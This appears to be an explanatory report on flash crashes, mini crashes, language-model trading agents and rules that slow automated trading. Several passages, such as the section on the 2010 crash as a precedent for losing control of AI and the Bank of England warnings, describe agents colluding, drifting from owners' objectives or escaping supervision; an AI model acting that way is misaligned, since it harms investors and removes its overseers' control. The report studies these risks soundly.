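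On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million mistakenly entered 58 million as the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to spread sales over the day, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators later fined Citigroup about £62 million, partly because the trader could dismiss a long list of warnings without reading it all.

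The Treasury episode of 15 October 2014 involved no comparable error. Five US government bodies examined it and found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no important news arrived during the 12 minutes. Both banks and high-speed firms had reduced the amounts they offered to trade, so a given order moved the price further. Trading volume nevertheless rose very high, and the investigators found an unusual amount of "self-trading", in which different programs at the same firm trade with each other. High volume was again a poor guide to how much anyone could sell without moving the price.

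Sterling crashed on 7 October 2016, just after midnight in London, when few people were trading it. A committee at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, found that several causes had combined. Some firms had sold options that became more costly as sterling fell, and they had to sell sterling to protect themselves, much as portfolio insurers had to sell shares in 1987. Falling prices also set off stop-loss orders. The Chicago exchange then paused trading in its sterling futures, and some firms that used the futures price to set their own prices stopped trading. The committee saw the crash as another in a series that had spread to markets that once seemed protected by their size.

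The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 started when President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Forced selling then pushed prices down further. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and borrows to hold $10,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the trader's money, so the exchange's program automatically sells the bitcoin before then, perhaps after a 9% fall. That sale lowers the price, which can trigger the forced sale of another trader's bitcoin at a slightly lower limit.

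The data company CoinGlass counted over $19 billion of positions that exchanges closed in this way within a day, and said the true total was probably higher. On Binance, the largest exchange, USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents, though it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued the USDe that traders had pledged as security at its own market's price, so the drop there forced more sales. It later paid affected customers about $283 million. Much of what outsiders know about the event comes from the exchanges.

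A crash can be caused partly by one firm and partly by many. Citigroup's $1.4 billion of sales was small for European stock markets, and prices fell so far partly because other firms pulled back from trading on a public holiday in Britain. The distinction still matters because the two kinds of cause need different remedies. Better checks at Knight would have prevented its loss, but each firm in the sterling crash could have followed its own rules correctly and still helped to cause it.

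### Price jumps too fast for people to see

Most sudden price moves are much smaller and end before anyone notices. On 7 October 2008, shares in the bank Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (Neil Johnson and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 such crashes and upward spikes in US shares between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

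Their data came from Nanex, which counts a crash if it meets three conditions:

- The price falls at least ten times in a row without rising.
- The whole sequence takes no more than 1.5 seconds.
- The total fall is more than 0.8%.

A spike is defined the same way, but with the price rising. Johnson and colleagues found that large moves abruptly became much more frequent among crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs roughly 650 milliseconds to notice that a king is in check, so the researchers inferred that people drop out of the market at about this point and leave trading to machines.

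They explained the jumps with a model of crowding. Each program follows whichever of its strategies has done best recently. A fast program has time to consider only a little information, and this limits the number of clearly different strategies. If each program looks only at whether the last three price changes were up or down, there are about

2^(3+1) = 16

such strategies. Among 160 programs, an average of ten share each strategy and will buy or sell at the same time. People use more information and take longer, so their decisions are more varied.

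In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) responded to an earlier draft of this study with a more ordinary explanation. They examined 5,140 of the jumps, from autumn 2008 and May 2010, and argued that most came from a type of order that US regulation had created.

The rules require traders to respect the best price on every exchange, but only for the quantity offered at that price, so better prices further down another exchange's book are unprotected. Traders can take advantage of this with an intermarket sweep order. The sender takes responsibility for sending orders to every exchange with the best price and can then trade very quickly through the rest of one exchange's book.

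Suppose a trader wants to sell 400 shares when two exchanges have these bids:

| | Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| Best bid | 100 shares at $50.00 | 100 shares at $50.00 |
| Next bid | 100 shares at $49.80 | 1,000 shares at $49.99 |
| Third bid | 100 shares at $49.50 | none |

The trader sends 100 shares to exchange B, as the rule requires, and 300 to exchange A. The price on A drops 1% to $49.50, though buyers on B would have taken all the remaining shares at $49.99. Exchange A would normally have to check for better prices elsewhere, but the order's label indicates that the sender has already done so.

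In the Goldman Sachs crash, 57 of the 58 trades were labelled as sweep orders. Golub and colleagues found that sweep orders started 68% of the jumps in their sample. Orders that exchanges themselves forwarded started another 5%, and the researchers could not classify the remaining 28%. The average jump lasted 413 milliseconds, consisted of 19 trades and moved the price 2.45%. Offers became scarcer and spreads widened afterwards, so even a jump that reversed at once could make trading more expensive.

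*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) found that a single market order, one that accepts the best prices available, caused the largest part of the move in at least 60% of the jumps it examined. A chain reaction between programs is therefore an unlikely explanation for those jumps. Fewer than 40% of all the jumps fully reversed within the next 100 trades.

Sweep orders explain how a price could jump, but not why someone wanted to sell so urgently at such poor prices. Public data don't identify who sent each order, so a series of sweep trades could come from one trader or from several programs reacting to the same signal. Golub and colleagues also chose the four months with the most jumps, including the worst of the financial crisis, and calmer periods may differ. Still, thousands of fast jumps are weak evidence of a machine ecology if a single large order can produce a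 jump of the kind seen in most cases. Johnson and colleagues' theory best fits the 28% of jumps that Golub and colleagues couldn't classify, and nobody has shown that those jumps came from crowding.

### Is the 2010 crash a precedent for losing control of AI?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of very capable AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the seller's program in the 2010 crash relied on the assumption that high volume means an easy market to sell in. The program kept following its instruction after that assumption became false, whereas a person might have noticed the change and stopped. Bostrom also observed that automation helped end the crash, because the exchange had set up its pause in advance for events too fast for people to handle.

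Nobody intended the crash, and nobody is known to have foreseen it. Each program did roughly what its owner had asked. The seller wanted to reduce its risk, the high-frequency traders wanted to keep their holdings small, and firms with automatic pauses wanted to avoid trading on bad data. These aims were reasonable, but the combined result was that a large company's shares briefly traded at a cent, so in this narrow sense the owners lost control of the result.

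Firms kept control of their programs and could switch them off. Many did, which contributed to the crash. No program resisted being switched off, and none of the explanations for the crash requires a program that learned from the event or improved itself. People then cancelled the worst trades, and the market opened as usual the next morning.

Falling prices also worked against the crash by making shares a better bargain, which gave buyers a growing reason to return once they trusted the prices. A runaway of the kind the scenario describes would instead need each step to make the next more likely. Selling can feed on itself for a while, as it did in 1987 and in the crypto crash, but it ends when the forced sellers have sold or when other people decide that the price is too low. It is less obvious what would reverse competition for better programs.

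Bostrom's point about the pause is harder to dismiss. A person watching the E-mini at 2:45:13 had 15 seconds to understand what was happening before it lost another 1.7%. A rule that people had written long before, when they had time to think, stopped the fall. Such a rule works only against dangers that people can describe in advance, and a six-point price move is much easier to describe than an AI system that is slowly becoming harder to supervise.

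Knight Capital may be a better precedent than the 2010 crash. Its staff knew something was wrong and had full authority over their own computers, but they misunderstood the cause, and their first attempt at a repair made matters worse while the firm was losing about $10 million a minute. The software was simple and did nothing to prevent a shutdown. A more capable system could be harder to diagnose, though Knight's failure also shows how much depends on ordinary engineering, such as checking that all eight servers run the same code.

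That kind of check wouldn't have helped on 6 May 2010. Waddell & Reed's program could have passed any test in which other traders' volume came from real buyers. Its weakness appeared only when high-frequency traders were passing contracts among themselves, which no firm could have reproduced by testing its own program alone.

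## Would many AI agents trading at once make crashes worse?

A firm can test its own trading program, but it can't see how thousands of others will react to the same news. By late 2026, some of those programs were language models. In simulations, a few hundred such agents were enough to start a crash or nearly double the size of one. In real markets, most firms still use agents to help people decide, and AI agents have caused no known crash.

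### Who lets an agent trade?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, published a survey of AI in finance in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*, found that 52% of finance firms used agents.

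Both surveys cover finance in general, so they count agents that have nothing to do with trading. Neither shows the share of orders on an exchange that comes from agents, the figure that matters most for a crash.

Some individual investors already let an agent trade for them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a figure from the US broker Robinhood of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. That is well under 1% of the more than 25 million customers who had money in their Robinhood accounts in 2025, but even a small group could matter in a small company's shares. If 3,000 agents each held $500 of the same company's shares, they could try to sell $1.5 million worth within seconds, which is more than the value of some small companies' shares traded in a whole day.

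Public contests give some idea of how language models trade with real money. In the first season of Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrency derivatives using the same market data and instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost between roughly 30% and 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last.

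The contest lasted about 17 days, or 0.047 years, which is far too short to rank the models. As with the trading signals discussed earlier, luck alone scatters the measured Sharpe ratios, here with a standard deviation of

1 / √0.047 = 4.6.

The best of six worthless strategies would typically show a ratio of nearly 6, so a winner's score says almost nothing about its skill.

The models traded differently despite their identical inputs. Nof1 reported that some bet on falling prices much more often than others, which is mild evidence against the idea that language models all behave alike. But the models also borrowed to enlarge their bets, which turns small differences in timing into large differences in profit, so the final results exaggerate how much the models disagreed.

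### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose 100 agents each hold 1,000 shares of the same company, and buyers normally take 10,000 shares for every 1% fall in price. When a worrying headline appears, 20 agents sell all their shares at once, and the price falls 2%.

Market makers can't tell whether the sellers know something they don't, so they halve the number of shares they are willing to buy at each price. The fall leads 15 more agents to sell, some because they follow trends and others because they have reached a loss limit. The price drops further, market makers again reduce the number of shares they will buy, and ten more agents sell. The table gives each fall as a percentage of the starting price.

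| Round | Shares sold | Shares bought per 1% fall | Fall in this round | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4% | 9% |

Each round has fewer sellers than the one before, but the price falls by more. If market makers had kept buying at the original rate, selling the same 45,000 shares would have lowered the price by only 4.5%.

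The first round also depends on the agents agreeing. If eight of the 20 had taken the headline as good news and bought 1,000 shares each, net sales would have been 4,000 shares and the price would have fallen 0.4%, perhaps too little to make anyone else sell.

A short formula shows when the process becomes dangerous. Let k be the number of shares that agents sell after each 1% fall, and D the number that buyers take per 1% fall. Each 1% fall then causes a further fall of g = k/D percent, and an initial fall F grows to

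F × (1 + g + g² + ...) = F / (1 − g),

as long as g is less than 1. Suppose D stays at 10,000. If agents sell 5,000 shares after each 1% fall, g is 0.5 and a 2% fall becomes 4%. If they sell 9,000, g is 0.9 and the same 2% becomes 20%. Once g reaches 1, the selling stops only when the agents have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive. Adding agents that behave alike therefore makes little difference at first and an enormous difference later.

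### Selling alike and selling first

One reason agents might sell together is that they rely on the same model or data. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading signal depends on a licensed language model it can't inspect. If the vendor updates the model, the fund's trades could change without setting off any alarm, because no single part of its system is broken. The fund also can't see whether rivals have trained similar models on the same news. If they have, its real risk depends on those rivals' decisions.

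Something similar happened in August 2007, with strategies that people had designed. One or more large funds that chose shares by formula had to sell quickly, probably to cut their borrowing. Many other funds held similar shares and lost money as prices moved, although they had no formal connection with the sellers. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation of such crowding between two AI agents, the risk that both would suffer a large loss at once rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data are entirely synthetic, so the figures illustrate the effect but don't estimate its size in any real market.

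Agents with nothing in common can also sell together if each expects the others to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) observe in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that a financial firm pursues profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and cares mainly about survival on the other one. When prices fall sharply, an AI that manages the firm's investments has to decide whether to sell or hold. Selling is a costly mistake if no crisis follows, but if one does, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt.

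To see how this can cause a crash, suppose two funds each hold shares worth $100 million and have borrowed to buy them. The next table shows what one fund ends up with, in millions of dollars. A fund that keeps its shares while the other sells ends up with only $80 million because its lender then forces it to sell at a low price.

| | Other fund holds | Other fund sells |
|---|---|---|
| This fund holds | 100 | 80 |
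| This fund sells | 95 | 88 |

If p is the probability that the other fund sells, holding is worth 100 − 20p on average and selling is worth 95 − 7p. Selling becomes the better choice when

p > 5 / 13, or about 38%.

Both funds would be better off if neither sold. But each will sell if it thinks the other is 40% likely to, even if neither believes the company has lost value.

If firms used a wider variety of models, their first reactions to a headline would vary more, and fewer crashes would start from a shared misreading. But a fund with a unique model would still have to guess what other funds will do, and it might rush to sell for the same reason they do.

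Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to speed up crises more than to create new causes of them. In their view, almost all crises come from too much borrowing, a rush for safety and mistrust between firms that can't see one another's financial condition. With AI, a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. People would have little time to learn that a rumour was false or to arrange emergency loans.

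They also doubt that learning from data will prepare an AI for a crisis. A typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in detail from the last. No dataset shows how other firms will respond under stress either, partly because the firms themselves don't know. An AI is therefore most likely to misjudge the situation in a crisis, when its decisions matter most.

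The argument is plausible but rests on economic theory and earlier crises, since no notable AI-driven crisis had happened when Danielsson and Uthemann wrote. People also rush to pull their money out when they expect others to, as depositors have done in bank panics for centuries. To show that AI makes this worse, researchers would have to compare AI agents with human traders in the same situation.

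### Do language-model traders herd?

Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, made such a comparison in a 2025 paper subtitled *Taming the Animal Spirits*. They gave language models a herding experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals. Participants trade an asset one after another, and each receives a private hint about its value and sees what earlier participants did.

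An example shows what a rational trader should do. Suppose an asset is worth either $0 or $100 with equal probability, and each hint is right 70% of the time. The first two traders get good hints and buy. If the price has adjusted to reflect both hints, it is now

100 × 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = $84.

The third trader gets a bad hint, which cancels one of the good ones and leaves a value of $70. This trader should sell, even though everyone so far has bought. A trader who follows the crowd and buys at $84 pays too much, and if many traders do this, they create a bubble.

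Hansen and Lee found that the language models made more rational decisions than the human participants had, because they relied mostly on their own hints and less on the market trend. This suggests that AI advice could reduce bubbles caused by people following one another. The models could still herd in other versions of the experiment, where following earlier traders was the profitable choice and the researchers instructed them to maximise profit.

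This result depends on each trader having a different hint. Real agents often read the same news, and when they do, agents that sensibly trust their own information will all act the same way. A group that resists herding in the laboratory can therefore still sell all at once after a headline.

Several experiments summarised by Wang and Saxena suggest that AI traders may act alike. In one, by Ross and colleagues, language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more alike. In another, giving agents the same instructions concentrated their trades. Other researchers found that eight language models' predictions of share prices tended to rise and fall together.

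One study found that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula shows what such a figure can imply. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters, a correlation of 0.68 gives 1.4. With a thousand, the same correlation gives less than 1.5. At that level of agreement, adding more agents would bring more money to the market but almost no new opinions.

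### One false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested how shared reactions could turn into a crash. They first gave three recent language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, shares in a company and showed them a fake headline. All three models sold all their shares. They did the same when shown a hoax press release from 2000 that had wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the US company Emulex in 16 minutes.

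People sold on a false story in 2000, so this kind of mistake isn't unique to the models. But a large group of models might act on the same false story more uniformly and quickly than people would. To study this, Wang and Saxena simulated a market with hundreds of agents that make decisions the way the tested models did.

With 400 agents, the fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its entire position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle (the time an agent takes to read, decide and trade). The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large companies' shares did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline.

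A second test needed no false news. Wang and Saxena started with a crash of about the size of the one in 2010, in which the simulated price fell 9.2%. When they added 400 agents whose model sells as prices fall, the drop grew to 17.3%. In terms of the earlier formula, this corresponds to a g of about

1 − 9.2 / 17.3 = 0.47,

so each 1% fall led to roughly another half a percent. The result applies only to agents that sell into a falling market. Agents that buy after a fall would have the opposite effect.

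The simulation is close to a worst case. Real investors use a range of models, write different instructions and hold different shares. A large fund would normally split a sale into many small orders, as the seller in 2010 did. The effect also depends on the size of the agents' holdings relative to the number of shares other traders will buy. The test shows that a few hundred similar agents can crash a market like the simulated one, but it doesn't show how many it would take to crash a real exchange.

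Wang and Saxena also examined 15 academic designs for language-model trading systems, because many builders copy a few published ones. The most widely used has more than 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Twelve of the 15 earned no credit in at least one of four areas: foreseeing a crash, reacting to it, limiting losses and recovering. No paper described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond, and no design both checked where news came from and looked for a second source before acting on it.

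The researchers could inspect published code for seven of the designs. None of it enforced a loss limit or a maximum position outside the language model. Two programs ran model-written code directly on the host computer, with no protected area to contain mistakes. Four lacked a part that their own paper or documentation described. In one of them, the missing part was the "risk agent".

The ratings involve a lot of judgement. When a language model applied the same criteria, it disagreed with the researchers on 53% of the individual ratings, and ratings based on code matched those based on papers in only 39 of 63 cases. It is therefore more certain that the published code lacks basic limits than that any design's exact score is right. But none of these programs includes the code that sends orders to a broker. Anyone trading with one has to add that code and might add limits too, so the findings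 apply less to commercial products than to the designs those products may copy.

### How the Bank of England's view changed

In 2024, Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described a thought experiment about "Val", a neural network that buys whatever is cheap and sells whatever is expensive. In calm markets, Val outperforms people. Investors move their money to it, human traders leave, and prices become more accurate. But the market loses some of the variety and spare capacity that would help it absorb a shock.

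He argued, in part, that a market's diversity comes from people's limitations. No human trader can read everything, so each notices different things. Once AI systems can use all the available data and firms have agreed on the best design, there is little profit in backing an alternative. With so much money following the same strategy, investors would also have to borrow more to earn the same return.

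Hall had seen a version of this as a young trader. In the 1990s, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included Nobel laureates, made so much money with mathematical trading that banks rushed to hire people who could do the same. The fund nearly collapsed in 1998 after a financial crisis in Russia, and the US central bank coordinated a rescue.

He also described a program that predicts other traders' sales and sells before they do, even when the asset is already cheap. It does this for profit, like the predatory traders described earlier, whereas the firms in Danielsson and Uthemann's race sell to survive.

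Hall emphasised that none of this described the market at the time. He understood that firms used deep learning to find trading signals but acted on them with simpler, more predictable programs. In October 2025, he told a committee of MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). He named herding among the risks to watch, and said part of the job was to ask whether the Bank's expectations were wrong.

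In January 2026, the MPs accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in an April letter titled *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

Breeden spoke more urgently that June in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal. She said the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Progress that spring had surprised the Bank of England. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, she said investors mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of agents could rise rapidly.

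Her most immediate concern for financial stability was AI agents' growing ability to help with cyberattacks. She also warned that trading agents responding to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives had drifted from what their owners or the public wanted. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that she thought people could not realistically supervise everything agents do. The Bank had begun running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which design features lead agents to herd.

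Hall gave a second speech on the subject, *Principals and Agents*, at a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) summarises his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity. Experiments with the learning speculators described earlier support the concern about collusion, but only in simulated markets.

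Five days later, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned of herd-like trading and self-learning programs that manipulate markets. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* also reports that 87% of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as an important risk to the financial system. That figure reflects several worries, including cyberattacks and a fall in AI companies' share prices, so it doesn't measure concern about trading agents.

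On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. Its summary links these incidents mainly to cyber and operational risk. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee also considered how markets could suffer when many agents respond to similar information. Over two and a half years, the Bank had moved from a thought experiment to a formal warning, largely because AI had become more capable and more independent. The published accounts of these warnings don't cite any market crash caused by trading agents.

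### Could AI traders make markets calmer?

Danielsson and Uthemann themselves expect AI to reduce volatility most of the time. If an AI judges a shock to be minor, its best choice is to buy while prices are temporarily low. In the earlier formula, k is then negative. If agents buy 5,000 shares after each 1% fall, g is −0.5, and a 2% fall shrinks to

2 / 1.5 = 1.3%.

The danger is that the same agents may switch to selling once a fall looks serious. Small movements would then become smaller and the rare large ones larger, which economists call fatter tails. Calm markets would be poor evidence of safety, because this theory predicts calm before a crash. Calm markets could also encourage investors to borrow more.

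More optimistically, AI traders may remain diverse. Hall conceded in 2024 that even if neural networks replaced every human trader, they might form a market as varied as today's, though he thought this unlikely. The models in Alpha Arena behaved differently when given the same instructions, and investors have an incentive to look for information that others lack. But Ross and colleagues found that more capable models act more alike. If that holds in other settings, diversity could shrink as models improve.

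Experiments with reinforcement learning also give mixed results. Aldridge and Krawciw describe later work by Dou and colleagues in which learning traders received imprecise information about a bubble. In some market conditions, the traders failed to coordinate, which stabilised prices. In others, they learned to ride the bubble together and made it worse. The outcome depended on the market as well as the learning method, so such programs can't be classed as stabilising or destabilising in general.

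A fair comparison also has to include how people trade. Human investors believed the Emulex hoax, and human-designed rules helped cause the crash of 1987. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a $45 billion fund that relied on its managers' judgement and still had to sell its investments in a hurry. An AI that reads a company's accounts before reacting to a rumour could do better, provided it has cash and no lender forces it to sell.

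Researchers have measured how language models respond to shared information and found that the responses are often similar. The crashes, however, have so far happened only in simulations, where researchers choose how many agents take part. Regulators who fear a market-wide meltdown are assuming that agents will come to control a large enough share of real trading to cause one. That share is hard to estimate because the effect doesn't grow in proportion to the number of agents. In the earlier example, if 100 agents together sell 5,000 shares after each 1% fall, ten such agents would turn a 2% fall into a 2.1% fall, while 180 would turn it into a 20% fall.

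## Which rules can slow or stop automated trading, and do they work?

Exchanges and regulators were trying to slow automated trading long before language models could trade. Some rules remove the reward for being first or make orders more expensive. Others halt trading when the market falls or require firms to check their own programs. A few rules have reduced sniping or given buyers time to return, but others have made trading more expensive for ordinary investors, and one in China probably sped up the crash it was supposed to stop.

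### Auctions instead of a race

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and matches them at a single price.

In the sniping example near the start, news raises a share's value to $31.60 while a market maker is still offering 300 shares at $31.51. In a continuous market, the first firm to arrive buys them and gains $27. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel. Suppose the news comes so late that it fails to do so, and the auction contains these orders:

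| Order | Shares | Price limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investor buys | 100 | $31.65 |
| Firm B buys | 300 | $31.59 |
| Firm A buys | 300 | $31.58 |
| Investor sells | 100 | $31.57 |
| Market maker sells (out-of-date offer) | 300 | $31.51 |

At $31.58, buyers want 700 shares and sellers offer only 400. At $31.60, buyers want only 100. At $31.59, both sides want to trade 400, so the exchange trades 400 shares at that price. The market maker loses one cent a share, or $3 instead of $27. Firm A gets nothing, even if its order arrived first. If a third firm had bid $31.60 for 300 shares, the price would have been $31.60 and the market maker would have lost nothing. Budish and colleagues say the auction turns competition on speed into competition on price.

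A small lead in speed is also worth much less. A firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals benefits only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, that happens with one piece of news in a thousand.

The drawback of batch auctions is that nobody can trade between them, so prices can't reflect new information until the next auction. In a simulation described by Aldridge, traders as a group gained 52% more from a continuous exchange with a public order book than from batch auctions, partly because even the most urgent traders had to wait half an interval on average. Which design does better depends on how much traders lose by waiting. With ten auctions a second, the average wait would be 50 milliseconds, which no human investor would notice.

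Some European exchanges already run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions may protect their users from sniping, but they rely on continuous markets for their prices. Aldridge cites a 2019 review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, which found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere.

Auctions might also make crashes less severe. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would leave more shares on offer, so a large order would be less likely to cause a small flash crash. *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2022) took orders from a continuous market and matched them in auctions. Auctions one second apart produced nearly the same trades and prices as the continuous market, but auctions one minute apart made crashes significantly less severe. The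 test kept the orders fixed, though real traders would change theirs if they had to wait a minute. The results also suggest that auctions frequent enough to be convenient would do little against a crash that lasts several minutes. *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation* (Ge and Yang, 2025) presents a model that predicts batching makes shares easier to trade but prices more volatile.

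### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The best real-world test came on 23 March 2020, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange made the opposite change, from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. If the theory is right, sniping should have increased.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar companies in South Korea, which had a comparable early experience of the pandemic. Market makers' losses from prices moving against them in the 15 seconds after a trade rose by 36.4% from their level under the auctions. Market makers' other costs and profits fell by 10.9%, which offset part of the increase. The cost of trading immediately rose by 5.1%, from about NT$1,120 to NT$1,180 for someone buying NT$1 million of shares.

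The increase came mainly from the most heavily traded shares, where races are probably most common. In the least traded third, the two effects cancelled out. Prices didn't become clearly more or less accurate.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), which reports that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and that spreads narrowed. Indriawan and colleagues found wider spreads and slightly fewer shares on offer. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, because an auction has no spread in the usual sense and researchers must infer one from the orders left unmatched. Citadel Securities also profits from continuous trading, so its analysis deserves more caution.

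The exchange was pleased with the switch, and its newsletter, the Taiwan Monthly, reported that orders had risen by nearly 50% and the value of trading by more than 80%. Trading also surged in many other countries during the pandemic, so the switch can't account for all of the increase. But Indriawan and colleagues found that volume also rose relative to South Korea, and they suspect that sniping caused much of that rise.

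According to Aldridge, the 2026 study that found gains for smaller companies' shares showed only a marginal effect on the accuracy of large companies' share prices. Continuous trading therefore seems to help most when few people trade a share and to do the most harm when many firms race to trade it.

None of this directly tests Budish and colleagues' proposal, because Taiwan's auctions were 50 times as long as a tenth-of-a-second interval. Length clearly matters, since *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that Taiwan's market improved overall when the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to five.

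### Slowing some orders but not others

A speed bump is a delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. IEX, a US exchange, sends orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable about 60 kilometres long, which delays them by 350 microseconds.

The delay helps because IEX can reprice some orders without sending them through the coil. An investor can, for example, tell IEX to keep an order at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. When prices change elsewhere, IEX moves the order before any sniper can reach it. The delay doesn't change who wins an ordinary race, since a sniper five microseconds ahead of a market maker is still ahead by five after both have waited 350. Edwin Hu, then an economist at the SEC, studied shares as IEX became a full exchange in 2016 and found that trading costs fell somewhat and prices became no less accurate.

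Other exchanges delay only orders that take an existing offer. If a market maker is two milliseconds slower than a sniper but the sniper's order is delayed by three, the market maker can still cancel its offer in time, which ends the race for that offer. TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced such a delay of one to three milliseconds in September 2015.

Researchers disagree about the results. Haoming Chen and colleagues (2017) found that market makers on Alpha lost less to better-informed traders, but market makers on other exchanges lost more and trading became more expensive overall. Market makers on Alpha could see a large order reach another exchange and withdraw their own offers before the rest of the order arrived. This is a real danger of one-sided delays, which protect market makers from ordinary investors who split an order between exchanges as well as from snipers. Those investors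 may then be unable to buy at the prices they see. Bank of Canada researchers (2018), however, found no evidence that the change had affected trading costs across the market.

US regulators have been cautious for similar reasons. In 2020, the SEC rejected a proposal by the exchange operator Cboe for a four-millisecond delay on orders that accept existing offers, because Cboe had not shown that the delay would treat traders fairly. The same year, the SEC allowed IEX to offer an order whose price automatically moves away from the market when a formula predicts an imminent price change. Citadel Securities sued to overturn that approval and lost in 2022.

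### Why exchanges don't end the race

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, by Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim, explains why exchanges might be reluctant to introduce auctions, even if auctions save investors money and should therefore attract business. US exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they keep only about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade, or 20 cents in total on a trade of 1,000 shares. They earn much more from selling fast data and space for traders' computers near their own, and auctions could reduce demand for both.

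An exchange that switched to batch auctions would win customers at first because its spreads would be narrower, but its rivals would then have to copy it. Once they all ran auctions, traders would no longer need to pay extra for a lead of a few microseconds, so the exchanges would lose their income from speed and again compete for trading fees. An exchange that foresees this has little reason to pay for the change and fight for regulatory approval. Budish, Lee and Shim therefore concluded that the market might need a modest push from a regulator.

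Indriawan and colleagues give another reason for exchanges to prefer continuous trading. It brings in more revenue, because sniping creates trades and exchanges charge for them. This incentive is weaker if fees are as low as Budish, Lee and Shim estimate. When the Taiwan study appeared in 2021, Cboe was the only US exchange operator with permission to run batch auctions. It planned to run them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges.

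An exchange gains little by being the first to stop selling speed, just as a trading firm can't safely stop buying it on its own. Some blockchains have instead auctioned priority openly, which sends part of the money to the network but leaves the advantage in place.

### Charging for orders and trades

A fast trading program may change or cancel hundreds of orders for every trade it makes. Charging for excess changes and cancellations could slow it down, but would also affect market makers, who cancel orders to avoid being sniped. Suppose a market maker earns $1 from buying and reselling 100 shares and updates its prices 500 times in between. A charge of one cent per update would cost it $5, so it would have to update less often or widen its spread.

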